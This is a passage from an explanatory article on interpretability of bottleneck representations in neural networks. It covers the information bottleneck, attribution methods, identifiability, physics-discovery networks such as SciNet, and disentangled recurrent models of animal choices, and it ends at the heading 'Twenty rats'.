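# Interpretability of bottleneck representations in learned predictors

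## What a bottleneck representation is and what it can guarantee

A bottleneck representation is a narrow intermediate description of an input that a learned model must use to make its prediction. The description may be a few numbers, a list of named concepts ("red wing", "hooked beak") or a short text. A modern neural network can contain billions of adjustable parameters, too many for anyone to read one by one, but five numbers seem few enough for a person to study. Physicists, psychologists and climate scientists have built models with bottlenecks to find out what a network learned from their data. Developers of image classifiers and language models have built them to check what a prediction depends on.

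The model has two parts. An encoder f turns the input x into the bottleneck representation z, and a prediction head g turns z into the prediction y:

$$z = f(x), \qquad y = g(z)$$

For a bird photograph, x is the grid of pixels, z might be a hundred scores for beak shape, wing colour and so on, and y is the species. The encoder is usually a large network. The head may be as simple as a weighted sum of the units of z, or it may be another deep network. Training adjusts both parts until the predictions match the known answers, called the target, on a set of examples. This doesn't determine what a unit of z stands for unless someone adds a requirement, such as a label for every concept. A unit whose meaning nobody fixed in advance is called a latent variable, and a unit with a name that people understand is called a concept.

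*Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (Dawid, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) defines a bottleneck as a layer with fewer units than the layers before and after it. They argue that all the information relevant to the prediction has to flow through that layer, so an analyst can study its few units and ignore the rest of the network. This argument holds only if the bottleneck is the only route from input to prediction. Many networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it back further on. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) notes that the layers of such networks do not necessarily form a chain. A path around the readable bottleneck is called a side channel, and a model that has one can make predictions without using the bottleneck at all.

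### Three kinds of narrowness

People call a representation narrow for different reasons, and the reasons do not imply one another.

The simplest bottleneck is a small number of units, or dimensions. This restricts information less than it seems to, because a single number can hold a great deal. For example, interleaving the digits of two measurements, 0.52 and 0.91, gives 0.5921, which contains both. Networks can do something similar. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that a network without noise and with smoothly increasing activation functions can store its whole input dataset in arbitrarily fine variations of its unit values. Such a network loses no information about the input.

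A representation can also be narrow in bits, meaning that it distinguishes only a few cases. Rounding its values or adding noise to them has this effect. Achille and Soatto stress that the representation with the least information may still have many dimensions.

The remaining kind restricts the form of z, either by allowing only a few units to be active at once or by requiring z to use a fixed vocabulary of named concepts or ordinary words. A layer of 1,024 units with exactly one on at a time carries at most 10 bits, but it can carry more if the active unit's strength varies. A score for a named concept can likewise carry more information than its name suggests. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a unit trained to predict one concept could in the worst case encode the entire input and still meet its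 training goal, an extreme form of what the field calls leakage.

The usual tool for getting few active units is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the activity of a model at one layer, a list of numbers h, and rewrites it as a weighted sum of entries from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) give in *FaCT*,

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b), \qquad h \approx uV$$

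Here V is the dictionary, with one entry per row, and u holds one strength per entry. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training rewards a close reconstruction of h while keeping most of u at zero, either by penalizing the total strength or by zeroing all but the k largest values. Training needs no labels, so people name the entries afterwards, if at all. A sparse autoencoder fitted to a finished model only describes that model. It becomes a bottleneck when the later layers receive only the reconstruction uV, as in the image classifier built by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues.

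### What a limit on information covers

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write X, Z and Y for the input, the bottleneck and the target as they vary across the data. Then

$$I(X;Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

gives the answer in bits. It is zero exactly when X and Z are independent, and it is one bit if, say, Z reveals the result of a single fair coin toss and nothing else about X.

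The basic theorem about chains is the data-processing inequality. If the encoder computes Z from X alone, and the head works from Z alone, then

$$I(g(Z);Y) \;\le\; I(Z;Y) \;\le\; I(X;Y)$$

Processing can preserve or lose information about the target, but it can never add any. A bottleneck therefore guarantees that two inputs with the same z get the same prediction, however complicated f and g are, so a model whose z can take four values makes at most four different predictions. A detail of the input that does not affect z also does not affect the output.

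Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned the idea into a training goal. They started from recorded speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, and the words survive in it. Someone who wants to identify the speaker, though, needs other features of the same recording. What counts as relevant depends on a second variable, Y, and their objective makes the dependence explicit. Among all encoders, including random ones, choose the one that minimizes

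$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

The loss rises by 1 for every bit the code keeps about x and falls by β for every bit it keeps about y. At β = 0, giving every input the same code minimizes the loss. As β grows, encoding finer distinctions that help predict y starts to lower the loss. The optimal encoder tends to give the same code to inputs that make the same values of y likely.

Achille and Soatto observe that the information bottleneck objective is a classifier's usual training loss plus a penalty on I(X;Z). Most models in practice are trained without that penalty. Some researchers have argued that networks compress anyway, and Goldfeld and Polyanskiy review the dispute. An early study reported a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. A later one found compression only with saturating activation functions such as tanh. A third traced the apparent compression to rounding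 in the measurements, which were actually detecting that inputs with the same label clustered together. A layer with few units and no noise is therefore not guaranteed to limit how many bits it carries about the input.

Even when the objective includes an information penalty, the penalty only constrains how much information the representation Z carries. Tishby and colleagues remark that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, deliberately left out questions of meaning, and they offer their method as a quantitative account of "meaningful" information. The method captures relevance to the chosen Y, but it doesn't determine what individual units mean, because mutual information stays the same under any reversible relabelling of Z. Achille and Soatto note that an ideal representation is therefore never unique, since every one-to-one recoding of it is equally good. The objective also doesn't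 require disentanglement, which they define as statistical independence between the units. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) points out that the standard objective is also unchanged by reversible transformations of the input and the target. Whether data and training single out one set of variables at all is the problem of identifiability.

### Two facts in one unit

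A staircase lamp shows how little the guarantee can amount to. Two switches control the lamp, one upstairs and one downstairs. Let a be 1 when the upper switch is up and b be 1 when the lower one is, and suppose the lamp is on when exactly one of them is up. A model has to predict the lamp from a photograph of the switches, through a bottleneck of a single unit, and training happens to arrive at

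$$z = 2a + b$$

The unit z takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, one for each position of the switches, and the lamp is on only when z is 1 or 2. A flexible head can predict the lamp perfectly from z, for example with the formula g(z) = z(3 − z)/2, which gives 0, 1, 1, 0. If the four positions are equally likely, a linear head does no better than a constant guess, because z and the lamp have zero correlation and the best-fitting line is flat at one half.

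The bottleneck has only one unit, z, the fewest possible, and the model predicts perfectly. An analyst who disables z finds that the predictions no longer depend on the photograph. This shows that z matters, but the same would be true of any useful model with a one-unit bottleneck. To discover the rule about the switches, the analyst still has to work out that z encodes a pair of facts as a single number.

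Stronger compression does not help here. With equally likely positions, z holds two bits about the switches, but predicting the lamp takes only one. The information-bottleneck objective would merge position 1 with 2 and 0 with 3, which saves a bit and loses no information about the lamp. But z would then encode only the lamp's state and lose the two facts about the switches that an explanation would have to mention. Mutual information also does not measure how easy a code is to read. The numbers 0 to 3 can be assigned to the four positions in 24 ways, all with the same mutual information, but if the two lamp-on positions get the numbers 2 and 3, the head needs only a single threshold.

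### Attribution in two stages

Attribution scores each input or bottleneck unit by its contribution to a prediction. Applied directly to an image's pixels, it produces a heat map, which is ambiguous. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of a red sports car. The map highlights the car but doesn't show whether the model responded to it being a car, being red or being sporty.

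A bottleneck lets the analyst explain a prediction in two stages. The first scores each unit of z for its contribution to the prediction. The second takes one unit and scores the parts of the input that produced its value. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, call these the "what" and the "where" of a prediction, and apply the procedure to hidden units of ordinary image networks. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, a plain heat map highlighted the head, but scoring the units showed that a dotted texture on the bird's torso contributed most. To map one unit, they block every other unit in its layer when tracing the prediction back to the pixels. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) does the same with a network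 that reads DNA, scoring each letter of the sequence for its effect through one chosen unit.

Four scoring methods recur in this literature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give the formulas for the first three side by side in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

- Gradient times input multiplies a unit's value by the slope of the output with respect to that unit. It describes the model's behaviour very close to the present input. *ConceptM$^3$oE* (2026), which applies it to concept units in a model for tissue images, warns that the result does not measure what would happen if a concept were absent.
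- Ablation replaces a unit with a baseline value, often zero, and records how far the output moves. It measures a real change in the output, but Ancona and colleagues show that the picture depends heavily on how many features one removes at a time.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit hands its share down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed, and the total stays constant.
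- Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each channel is a coarse map of the picture. It averages these maps with weights taken from the gradients, as *AttributionLab* (2023) summarizes it, and projects the result back onto the image.

The lamp model shows how far such scores can diverge. Here are two of them for the single unit z, with the flexible head from above and zero as the baseline:

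| a | b | z | Prediction | Gradient times input | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −4.5 | 0 |

The lamp is on in both middle rows, but gradient times input has opposite signs there. In the last row, gradient times input is strongly negative, while ablation shows no influence. Ablation uses a baseline of zero, which is itself a position of the switches, with both down. Relevance propagation assigns the whole score to z because no other unit can receive it.

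The second stage is exact in this model but still misleading. The value 2a + b splits into 2a from the upper switch and b from the lower, so the upper switch gets twice the credit. This factor of two comes from the code, not from the lamp, which depends on both switches in the same way.

Agreement between methods can be weak evidence, because different methods sometimes compute the same thing. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version of relevance propagation is identical to gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, as is the case in many networks. Keeping total relevance constant doesn't make an attribution reliable either. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the method, gives a rule that conserves relevance but assigns every input the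 same sign as the prediction, so evidence against a class counts as evidence for it.

A classifier can be designed to avoid this approximation. In the classifier of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, every layer acts on a given input as a matrix multiplication with no constant term. The concepts' contributions therefore add up exactly to the class score, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to a concept's activity. For one picture of a school bus, a "yellow" concept supplied 4.3% of the class score. This decomposition measures how much each concept contributed, but it can't establish whether "yellow" is the right name for the concept.

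### Three questions for any bottleneck

One test is whether the prediction can be explained in the terms of its field. For the lamp, the explanation would be a sentence about switches. For a physical system, it would be an equation in quantities that physicists use, and for an X-ray, a set of findings that a radiologist would recognize. Neither high scores for unnamed units nor a perfect prediction is enough to meet this test.

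One way to check latent variables or attributions is to see whether they agree with known patterns. Dawid and colleagues give an example from magnetism. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer, received simulated grids of tiny magnets that point up or down. Its latent variable had an almost linear relationship with the grid's overall magnetization. This is good evidence about what the variable represents, and it was available because physicists already knew magnetization was important. An analyst can compare a latent variable only with quantities that someone already suspects are important, as Dawid and colleagues concede, so this check works best on systems that are already well understood.

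Whether people can understand the features depends on who is reading them. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to the patient, and conclude that interpretability is inherently subjective. They add that even a familiar label may not help, since the concept it labels can differ from what the reader means by the word.

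## Physics: recovering variables that are already known

Comparing a latent variable with a known pattern is easiest in simulated physics, where the person running the simulation chose the true variables and can look up their values. Recovering these variables adds nothing to physics, but it tests whether a network trained only to predict will put recognizable quantities into its bottleneck, and what else it needs to do so.

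Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, ran the best-known test of this kind, with a network called SciNet. Its design imitates the way a physicist works. Someone who has watched a particle move at constant speed doesn't need the whole list of observed positions, because its starting position and speed are enough to work out where it will be at any later time. In SciNet, the encoder turns a series of observations o into a few latent variables z, and the head receives z together with a question q:

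$$z = f(o), \qquad a = g(z, q)$$

For the particle, q is a time and the answer a is a position. The training data contain observations, questions and correct answers, but no speeds. Because the encoder does not receive the question, z has to hold the information needed to answer any of the questions. It can omit everything else, whereas the middle layer of an autoencoder has to keep enough to rebuild the whole input.

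For each unit i, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the head receives a random draw from the normal distribution that they define. Up to a constant, the loss for one example with correct answer a* is

$$\lVert a - a^* \rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \log \sigma_i^2\right)$$

The sum is smallest when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, in which case the units carry only noise. Training moves a unit away from that state only if the answers improve enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty also pushes the units towards being statistically independent of one another. SciNet's loss comes from the β-VAE, a noisy kind of autoencoder.

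A single number can hold two measurements if their digits alternate, so the number of units in a bottleneck does not necessarily show how many quantities it encodes. Iten and colleagues therefore require the head to be a smooth function. They prove that if the answers depend on n independent quantities, such a head needs at least n units, because a smooth map cannot spread a line over a whole square. Separating alternating digits is not smooth. The output of a real network can still change very sharply, so the count has to be checked by experiment. Iten and colleagues did so by training networks with bottlenecks of different widths on qubits, the two-level systems of quantum computing. The prediction error fell until the bottleneck had two units for one qubit and six for a pair, which are the numbers of parameters in the textbook description.

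### A pendulum and two planets

The pendulum experiment used simulated motion that obeys

$$m\ddot{x} = -\kappa x - b\dot{x}$$

where κ is the spring constant and b the damping factor. Iten and colleagues fixed the mass, the starting amplitude and the phase, and drew κ between 5 and 10 and b between 0.5 and 1 for each example. The encoder received 50 positions from the first five seconds. The question was a time within the first ten seconds, and the answer was the position at that time. SciNet had three latent units, one more than it needed.

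After training, the network's error was below 2% of the starting amplitude. To see what the units encoded, Iten and colleagues plotted each unit's activity against the known κ and b. One unit varied almost linearly with b and hardly at all with κ, and another varied almost linearly with κ alone. The third stayed nearly constant, which is what the penalty should produce in a unit that doesn't improve the predictions.

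In the planetary experiment, the network received two angles, the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and had to predict the same angles for the following weeks. The simulation used circular orbits and 3,665 weekly dates within Copernicus's lifetime. The bottleneck had two units, and the network used both. Iten and colleagues also required z to change by the same vector c every week.

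$$z(t+1) = z(t) + c$$

Earth and Mars each advance by a fixed angle every week as seen from the Sun. The angle of Mars observed from Earth does not change this steadily, because Mars sometimes appears to slow down and reverse. SciNet predicted the observed angles with an error below 0.4% of a full circle, and each of its bottleneck units held a linear combination of the two Sun-centred angles.

The result is impressive, but it depends heavily on the restriction to a fixed weekly step. One of the two angles is also easy to get, because the direction from Earth to the Sun is exactly opposite to the direction from the Sun to Earth. The encoder only had to work out the position of Mars. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the experiment with a learned differential equation in place of the fixed step. The learned rates of change were constant, so the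 uniform motion did not have to be imposed. The two units again held linear combinations of the Sun-centred angles.

### Why the variables are not unique

The planetary network mixed the angles because nothing in its training favoured keeping them apart. If two angles each advance at a constant rate, so does any weighted sum of them. The general problem is identifiability. Suppose a bottleneck holds two quantities p and q, and the head computes g(p, q). Another network could hold s = p + q and d = p − q instead, with the head

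$$g'(s, d) = g\!\left(\frac{s+d}{2}, \frac{s-d}{2}\right)$$

Both networks give the same answer to every question, so the prediction error cannot favour either of them.

Requiring the units to be independent is not enough to recover the original variables. If p and q are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero, then (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2 are also independent and follow that distribution. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that infinitely many recodings of this kind exist for any set of two or more independent variables with a probability density. Each recoding is one-to-one and leaves the joint distribution unchanged, yet every new variable depends on every old one. For uniformly distributed variables, for example, one can transform each to a normal distribution,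 rotate the result and transform each new variable back to a uniform distribution.

Locatello and colleagues call a representation disentangled if a change in one true factor changes only one unit. This is stricter than statistical independence. Their theorem implies that no method can guarantee disentanglement from the observations alone, because the original variables and the recoded ones generate exactly the same observations. SciNet also trains on answers, but these depend on the system only through z, so z can be recoded in the same way if the head is adjusted to match.

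The theorem does not rule out success in practice. Real data may have structure that a suitable method can exploit, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally settle on the separated solution. Locatello and colleagues tested how often this happens by training more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with six methods, including the β-VAE. The random starting point and settings such as the penalty strength mattered more than the choice of method. They found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. Iten and colleagues report that SciNet worked on all the examples they tried, but they tried only four systems. They also state that the match with textbook variables assumes uncorrelated sampling. A pendulum data set in which stiff springs also tended to be heavily damped would violate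 that assumption.

A unique answer requires a further assumption or more information. Labels for the true factors are enough. If the observations are a linear mixture of independent sources that are not normally distributed, the sources can be recovered up to their order and scale. The planetary experiment makes a weaker assumption, that the learned variables change by a constant amount each week. This excludes the Earth-based angle of Mars but allows every linear combination of the Sun-centred angles.

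Poulsen Nautrup, Metger and colleagues (2020), in *Operationally meaningful representations of physical systems in neural networks*, propose an assumption closer to scientific practice. They argue that physicists describe a particle by its mass m and charge q because some experiments depend on only one of them. If the particle were described by m + q and m − q instead, answering a question about mass alone would require both numbers. The paper therefore uses several heads, each with its own set of questions, and adds a penalty for every unit that a head uses. In practice, a learned amount of noise hides the units that a head does not need.

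Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues tested this on two particles with varying masses and charges. Two of the heads had to solve a problem that involves only one particle's mass, and the other two had to solve one in which the particles also attract or repel each other. Of the three latent units, two stored the individual masses and the third stored roughly the product of the charges. This is reasonable because the force between the particles depends on the charges only through their product. To get the individual charges, the researchers had to split the encoder in two and give each half data from experiments on only one particle. Neither half could then compute the product, and each stored its own particle's charge.

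The representation is unique only to the extent that different questions require different variables. In a further experiment with a pair of qubits, three units described each qubit, but they held mixtures of the three standard components. Every head that made predictions about a qubit needed all three components, so training did not reward separating them.

### Fitting a formula to a unit

Even a unit that holds a single quantity may hold it on an unfamiliar scale. In the magnetization example, the relationship between the unit's value and the magnetization is not linear near a magnetization of −1. Dawid and colleagues argue that the unit can still be identified with the magnetization because the relationship is one-to-one, and that the same would be true if the curve were S-shaped. By the same reasoning, the plot cannot show whether the unit holds the magnetization or, say, its cube. A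 unit that held the square, however, would lose the direction of the magnets.

The pendulum is ambiguous in the same way. Iten and colleagues describe the unit that varies with κ sometimes as the spring constant and sometimes as the frequency. Their plot fits both descriptions because, with such weak damping and a mass of 1, the frequency is nearly √κ, which is almost a straight line for κ between 5 and 10.

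This causes trouble for anyone who wants to turn a unit into an equation. Fitting a formula to the unit's values would also mean fitting the arbitrary change of scale, which may be very complicated. Patel and Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, avoid this by ignoring the values. They write the unit as f(x) = φ(c(x)), where c is the quantity of interest and φ an unknown invertible function. By the chain rule,

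$$\nabla f(x) = \varphi'(c(x))\,\nabla c(x)$$

The factor φ′ is a single number at each point, so it changes the length of the gradient but leaves it on the same line. Suppose a unit's value is E³, where E = (x² + v²)/2 is the energy of a mass on a spring. The gradient of E with respect to position and velocity is (x, v), and the gradient of E³ is 3E²(x, v), which points the same way. Patel and Wetzel scale all gradients to length one and use a search program to evolve formulas until their gradients point the same way as the unit's.

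They tried this on encoders that had learned to tell whether two measurements came from the same trajectory. A quantity that stays constant along each trajectory and differs between trajectories is ideal for this task. Some of the results for particles of mass 1 are:

| Potential | Known conserved quantity | Recovered formula |
|---|---|---|
| x²/2 | v²/2 + x²/2 | v² + x² |
| x²/2 + x⁴/4 | v²/2 + x²/2 + x⁴/4 | v² + x² + 0.513x⁴ |
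| x²/2 + exp(x + 1) | v²/2 + x²/2 + exp(x + 1) | v² + x² + exp(x + 1.684) |
| −1/r², in a plane | x₁v₂ − x₂v₁ | x₂v₁ − x₁v₂ |

The recovered energies are twice the textbook values, and the angular momentum in the last row has the opposite sign. Both differences are invertible changes of scale. After the doubling, the exact constants would be 0.5 and about 1.693, so the errors in the recovered constants are small.

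Searching for a formula comes closer to an explanation in the field's terms than a plot does, since nobody has to guess the right quantity. The researcher still chooses the inputs and the operations the search uses to build formulas. The method also doesn't control which quantity the network learns. In experiments with matrices, the networks tended to learn the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. To obtain the determinant, Patel and Wetzel had to give all the matrices in each comparison the same trace, so they already had to know about the trace. If a unit mixes two quantities, the formula will contain the mixture. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) reports such a case for a classifier. Across the paper's six experiments, the method recovered the exact form of the decision function four times and a good approximation twice.

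### A separate bottleneck for every input

A bottleneck that comes after all the inputs have mixed gives no direct record of where its information came from. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with Full Complexity by Constraining Feature Information*, move the bottleneck to the front. Each input X_i passes through its own noisy encoder, which produces a compressed version U_i, and a head of any complexity combines them all. The loss is the information-bottleneck objective with one penalty per input (β now multiplies the penalties):

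$$\mathcal{L} = \beta \sum_i I(U_i; X_i) - I(U_1, \dots, U_N;\, Y)$$

Each input's attribution is then the number of bits that its bottleneck lets through after training. For the staircase lamp, separate bottlenecks would give the two switches equal attributions, because predicting the lamp perfectly requires exactly one bit from each.

The usual way to make attributions readable is to restrict the head to a sum of separate effects, one for each input. This can make predictions less accurate. On bicycle-hire records, Murphy and Bassett list errors of about 100 for two such models and about 50 for one that also allows pairs of inputs to interact. Their own method leaves the head unrestricted.

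Murphy and Bassett (2023), in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, applied it to a simulated glass, a disordered packing of small and large particles. Under shear, a glass deforms in sudden local rearrangements. They predicted whether a neighbourhood was about to rearrange, using 100 measurements of how densely particles fill rings at different distances from its centre. Raising β during a single training run produced a series of models, from one with nearly unrestricted access to the measurements to one with no information from them.

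| Information allowed, all inputs together | Accuracy, slowly cooled glass | Accuracy, rapidly cooled glass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 71.8% | 69.5% |
| 20 bits | 91.3% | 85.4% |

Beyond 20 bits, accuracy was comparable to that of a standard linear classifier using the full measurements. For the slowly cooled glass, the most useful single bit came mostly from two density measurements, one for each particle size, in rings near the centre where particles are usually scarce. The encoders learned a threshold for each measurement and passed on, roughly, only whether the density was above it. With 20 bits, one encoder for the rapidly cooled glass effectively counted the particles in a ring.

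Murphy and Bassett compared these allocations with the radial distribution functions, standard curves of how particle density varies with distance in the whole material. The additional bits came from rings that correspond to particular peaks and troughs of those curves. This matches a known pattern only loosely, because the curves describe average structure and don't predict which rings should matter for rearrangement. A second experiment gave stronger evidence. When the inputs were the positions of individual particles instead of ring densities, the encoders again kept information about distance from the centre and almost none about direction.

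The bits measure how much of an input the model uses. They don't show whether a high density makes rearrangement more or less likely, or how the head combines the inputs. The division of bits among inputs is also not always unique. If two inputs are identical, moving bits from one to the other doesn't change the loss.

### How wide should the bottleneck be?

SciNet's planetary bottleneck had two units because its designers knew there were two angles. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, instead determined the number of variables from the data. Their inputs were videos of a simulated frictionless pendulum, with each frame reduced to 28 by 28 grey pixels. A single encoder compresses both a short window of frames and another window that starts one frame later. Training maximizes the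 mutual information between the two compressed versions, with only a weak penalty on what they retain, and does not involve reconstructing the video.

They then widened the bottleneck until the mutual information stopped rising, which happened at two units. Two is the correct number, since an angle and an angular velocity fully describe the pendulum's state. The same test selected windows of two frames, which makes physical sense because a single frame shows the angle but not how fast it is changing.

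Martini and colleagues compared the learned state with the true one by training small separate networks, called probes, to read the pendulum's angle and velocity from the bottleneck. The probes could read both from a bottleneck of two units but neither from a bottleneck of one. Plotted in the plane of the two units, the trajectories formed a ring-like shape. The angle varied around the ring and the velocity varied from the inside to the outside, so neither unit alone represents the angle or the velocity. The ring arises because an angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, which a continuous encoder can't represent with one unit. Iten and colleagues had the same difficulty with qubits, where a third unit reduced the error slightly even though two parameters are enough.

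Martini and colleagues point out that mutual information does not fix the coordinates, so another training run could produce a very different-looking picture of the same physics. The probes avoid this problem only because the true angle and velocity are available. For an unknown system, the researchers suggest checking forecasts under new conditions or fitting equations to the learned variables. Their results also come from clean simulated video and from the best of ten training runs for each setting.

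Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, found by contrast that a network can predict better when its bottleneck has more units than the system has state variables. They simulated systems with three state variables, such as the chaotic Lorenz system, and converted each state into ten noisy channels by a random rotation. A recurrent network with a bottleneck had to predict the next time step, including for rotations and systems absent from training. The error kept falling until the bottleneck had ten units, as many as there were input channels.

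The learned state was still essentially three-dimensional within those ten units. Rajpal and Goodman extracted its three main directions and compared them with the true state by canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of variables that correlate best. The match was also closest at ten units. When Martini and colleagues gave the pendulum network eight units, the learned state similarly stayed close to two-dimensional, and the results varied less from run to run. It therefore seems safer to make the bottleneck wider than necessary and measure the dimension of what it learned than to infer the dimension from the number of units. However, a wider bottleneck gives a person more units to interpret, and these need not correspond to physical variables.

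A good match in one network does not show that other networks would learn the same state. In *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained networks with 100 different settings of their fixed parts and measured how much information each learned state carried about the true one. They computed a score that is 1 if this amount reveals nothing about a network's settings and 0 if it reveals as much as the network's raw activity does. The score rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 during training. It still reached about 0.85 when they scrambled the prediction targets, so only part of the rise comes from learning the dynamics. Because the score compares amounts of information, not the variables themselves, two networks could match perfectly even if one held p and q and the other held p + q and p − q.

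## Animal and human choices: networks with a handful of memory variables

In simulated physics, a researcher can look up the true variables after training, but this is impossible with a rat. A psychologist sees only the animal's choices and their outcomes, and has to infer which quantities it carried in memory from one decision to the next. A standard experiment for this purpose is the two-armed bandit, named after slot machines. On each trial, the rat chooses left or right and then receives a reward or nothing. Each side has its own reward probability, and both probabilities drift during the session, so the rat has to keep learning. A model is trained to predict the rat's actual next choice, including mistakes, from its past choices and rewards.

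The bottleneck in such a model lies between trials. Whatever the model uses from the past has to fit into the variables that it carries forward. The encoder is a rule that updates these variables after every trial, and the prediction head turns them into a probability of choosing left. Traditional cognitive models have the same structure, except that a researcher writes the update rule by hand. In the best-known one, Q-learning, the memory consists of one value for each action, a running average of the rewards that followed it. After a trial with reward r (1 or 0), the value of the chosen side becomes

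$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha r$$

where α is the learning rate. The value of the other side stays the same.

A recurrent neural network, which feeds its internal state back into itself at every step, can instead learn an update rule from the data. It often predicts choices better than the hand-made models, but its state may have dozens of units that all influence one another.

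### A cost for every channel

In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) designed a recurrent network whose memory a person might be able to interpret. Their disentangled recurrent network has five latent variables, each updated by its own network with three hidden layers of five units. A smaller network makes the predictions.

Information reaches the next trial only through noisy channels. A channel takes a number x and passes on a random draw

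$$\tilde{x} \sim \mathcal{N}(mx,\, v)$$

Training sets the multiplier m and the noise variance v separately for each channel. Every latent variable goes through one channel on its way to the next trial, and every input to an update network goes through another. The inputs are the last choice, the last reward and the five latent variables, so there are 5 latent channels and 35 update channels. From these noisy inputs, the update network for latent variable i computes a weight w and a target u, and the variable moves part of the way towards the target:

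$$z_i(t) = (1-w)\,\tilde{z}_i(t-1) + w\,u$$

A weight of 0 leaves the variable alone, and a weight of 1 overwrites it.

Each channel adds a cost to the training loss on every trial. The cost is the penalty that SciNet puts on its bottleneck, applied here to memory:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m^2x^2 + v - \ln v - 1\right)$$

A closed channel has m = 0 and v = 1, so its penalty is zero and it transmits only noise. An open channel typically has m near 1 and very little noise. With m = 1, v = 0.01 and x = 0.5, the penalty is ½(0.25 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or about 1.93.

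The total loss is the prediction error plus β times the sum of all channel penalties. At β = 0.001, the open channel in the example adds 0.0019 per trial. Guessing at random between two sides gives a prediction error of 0.693 per trial, so opening the channel lowers the total loss if it reduces this error by more than about 0.3%. At β = 0.03, the reduction would have to exceed about 8%. The number of variables the network uses therefore depends on β as well as on the animal.

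### Agents with known variables

Before turning to animals, Miller and colleagues tested the network on choices from simulated agents, whose variables they knew. The first was a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.3, which played 1,000 sessions of 500 trials. It chose left with probability

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3(Q_{\text{left}} - Q_{\text{right}})}}$$

Suppose both values are 0.5. The agent goes left and gets a reward, so the left value becomes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, while the right value stays at 0.5. The probability of going left again rises from 50% to 61%. If the agent goes left again and gets no reward, the left value falls to 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455 and the probability drops to 47%. A disentangled network can make the same update with w = 0.3 and u = r after a left choice, and w = 0 after a right choice. The update network needs only the choice and the reward as inputs.

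The trained network did essentially this, with exactly two of its five latent channels open. The variables in these channels followed the agent's two values over the session, although they were centred on 0 instead of 0.5. Each variable changed only after a choice of its side. Both update networks had open channels for choice and reward. Miller and colleagues judged the match from plots and did not report a correlation.

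The penalty on open channels favours these two variables over their sum and difference. Prediction error alone would not have done so, because of the identifiability problem. The new sum depends on the old value of the chosen side, which a network storing the sum and difference would have to work out from both. The same is true of the new difference. Each update would therefore read three inputs instead of two, so six update channels would be open instead of four.

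The second agent, an actor-critic, also has two variables. One is a running average of recent rewards from both sides. The other is a preference for left over right, which moves towards the chosen side if the reward was better than that average and away from it if the reward was worse. Two latent channels again stayed open. One variable received only the reward, and the other received the choice, the reward and the first variable. An analyst can see this from the list of open channels, without plotting the variables. A third test used an agent that counted clicks from two sides and chose the side with more. A single variable was enough for this, and the network used one.

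These results hold for suitable values of β. Miller and colleagues tried nine values between 0.00001 and 0.1, training three networks with each. The largest values produced networks that were simpler than the agent and predicted worse. The smallest produced networks that predicted well but had unnecessary open channels. The simplest network that predicted well had the right structure, so an analyst could find it without knowing the agent's structure in advance.

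A small network without channel penalties is not a reliable substitute for one with them. Miller and colleagues also trained ordinary recurrent networks with two units on the same data. Adding more units improved the fit to the Q-learner and the actor-critic by at most about 0.02 percentage points, so the two-unit networks had captured nearly everything predictable in the data. For the Q-learner, the units often matched the agent's two values. For the actor-critic, however, each unit's update depended on the other unit and on both inputs, and neither unit corresponded to one of the agent's variables.

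### Twenty rats

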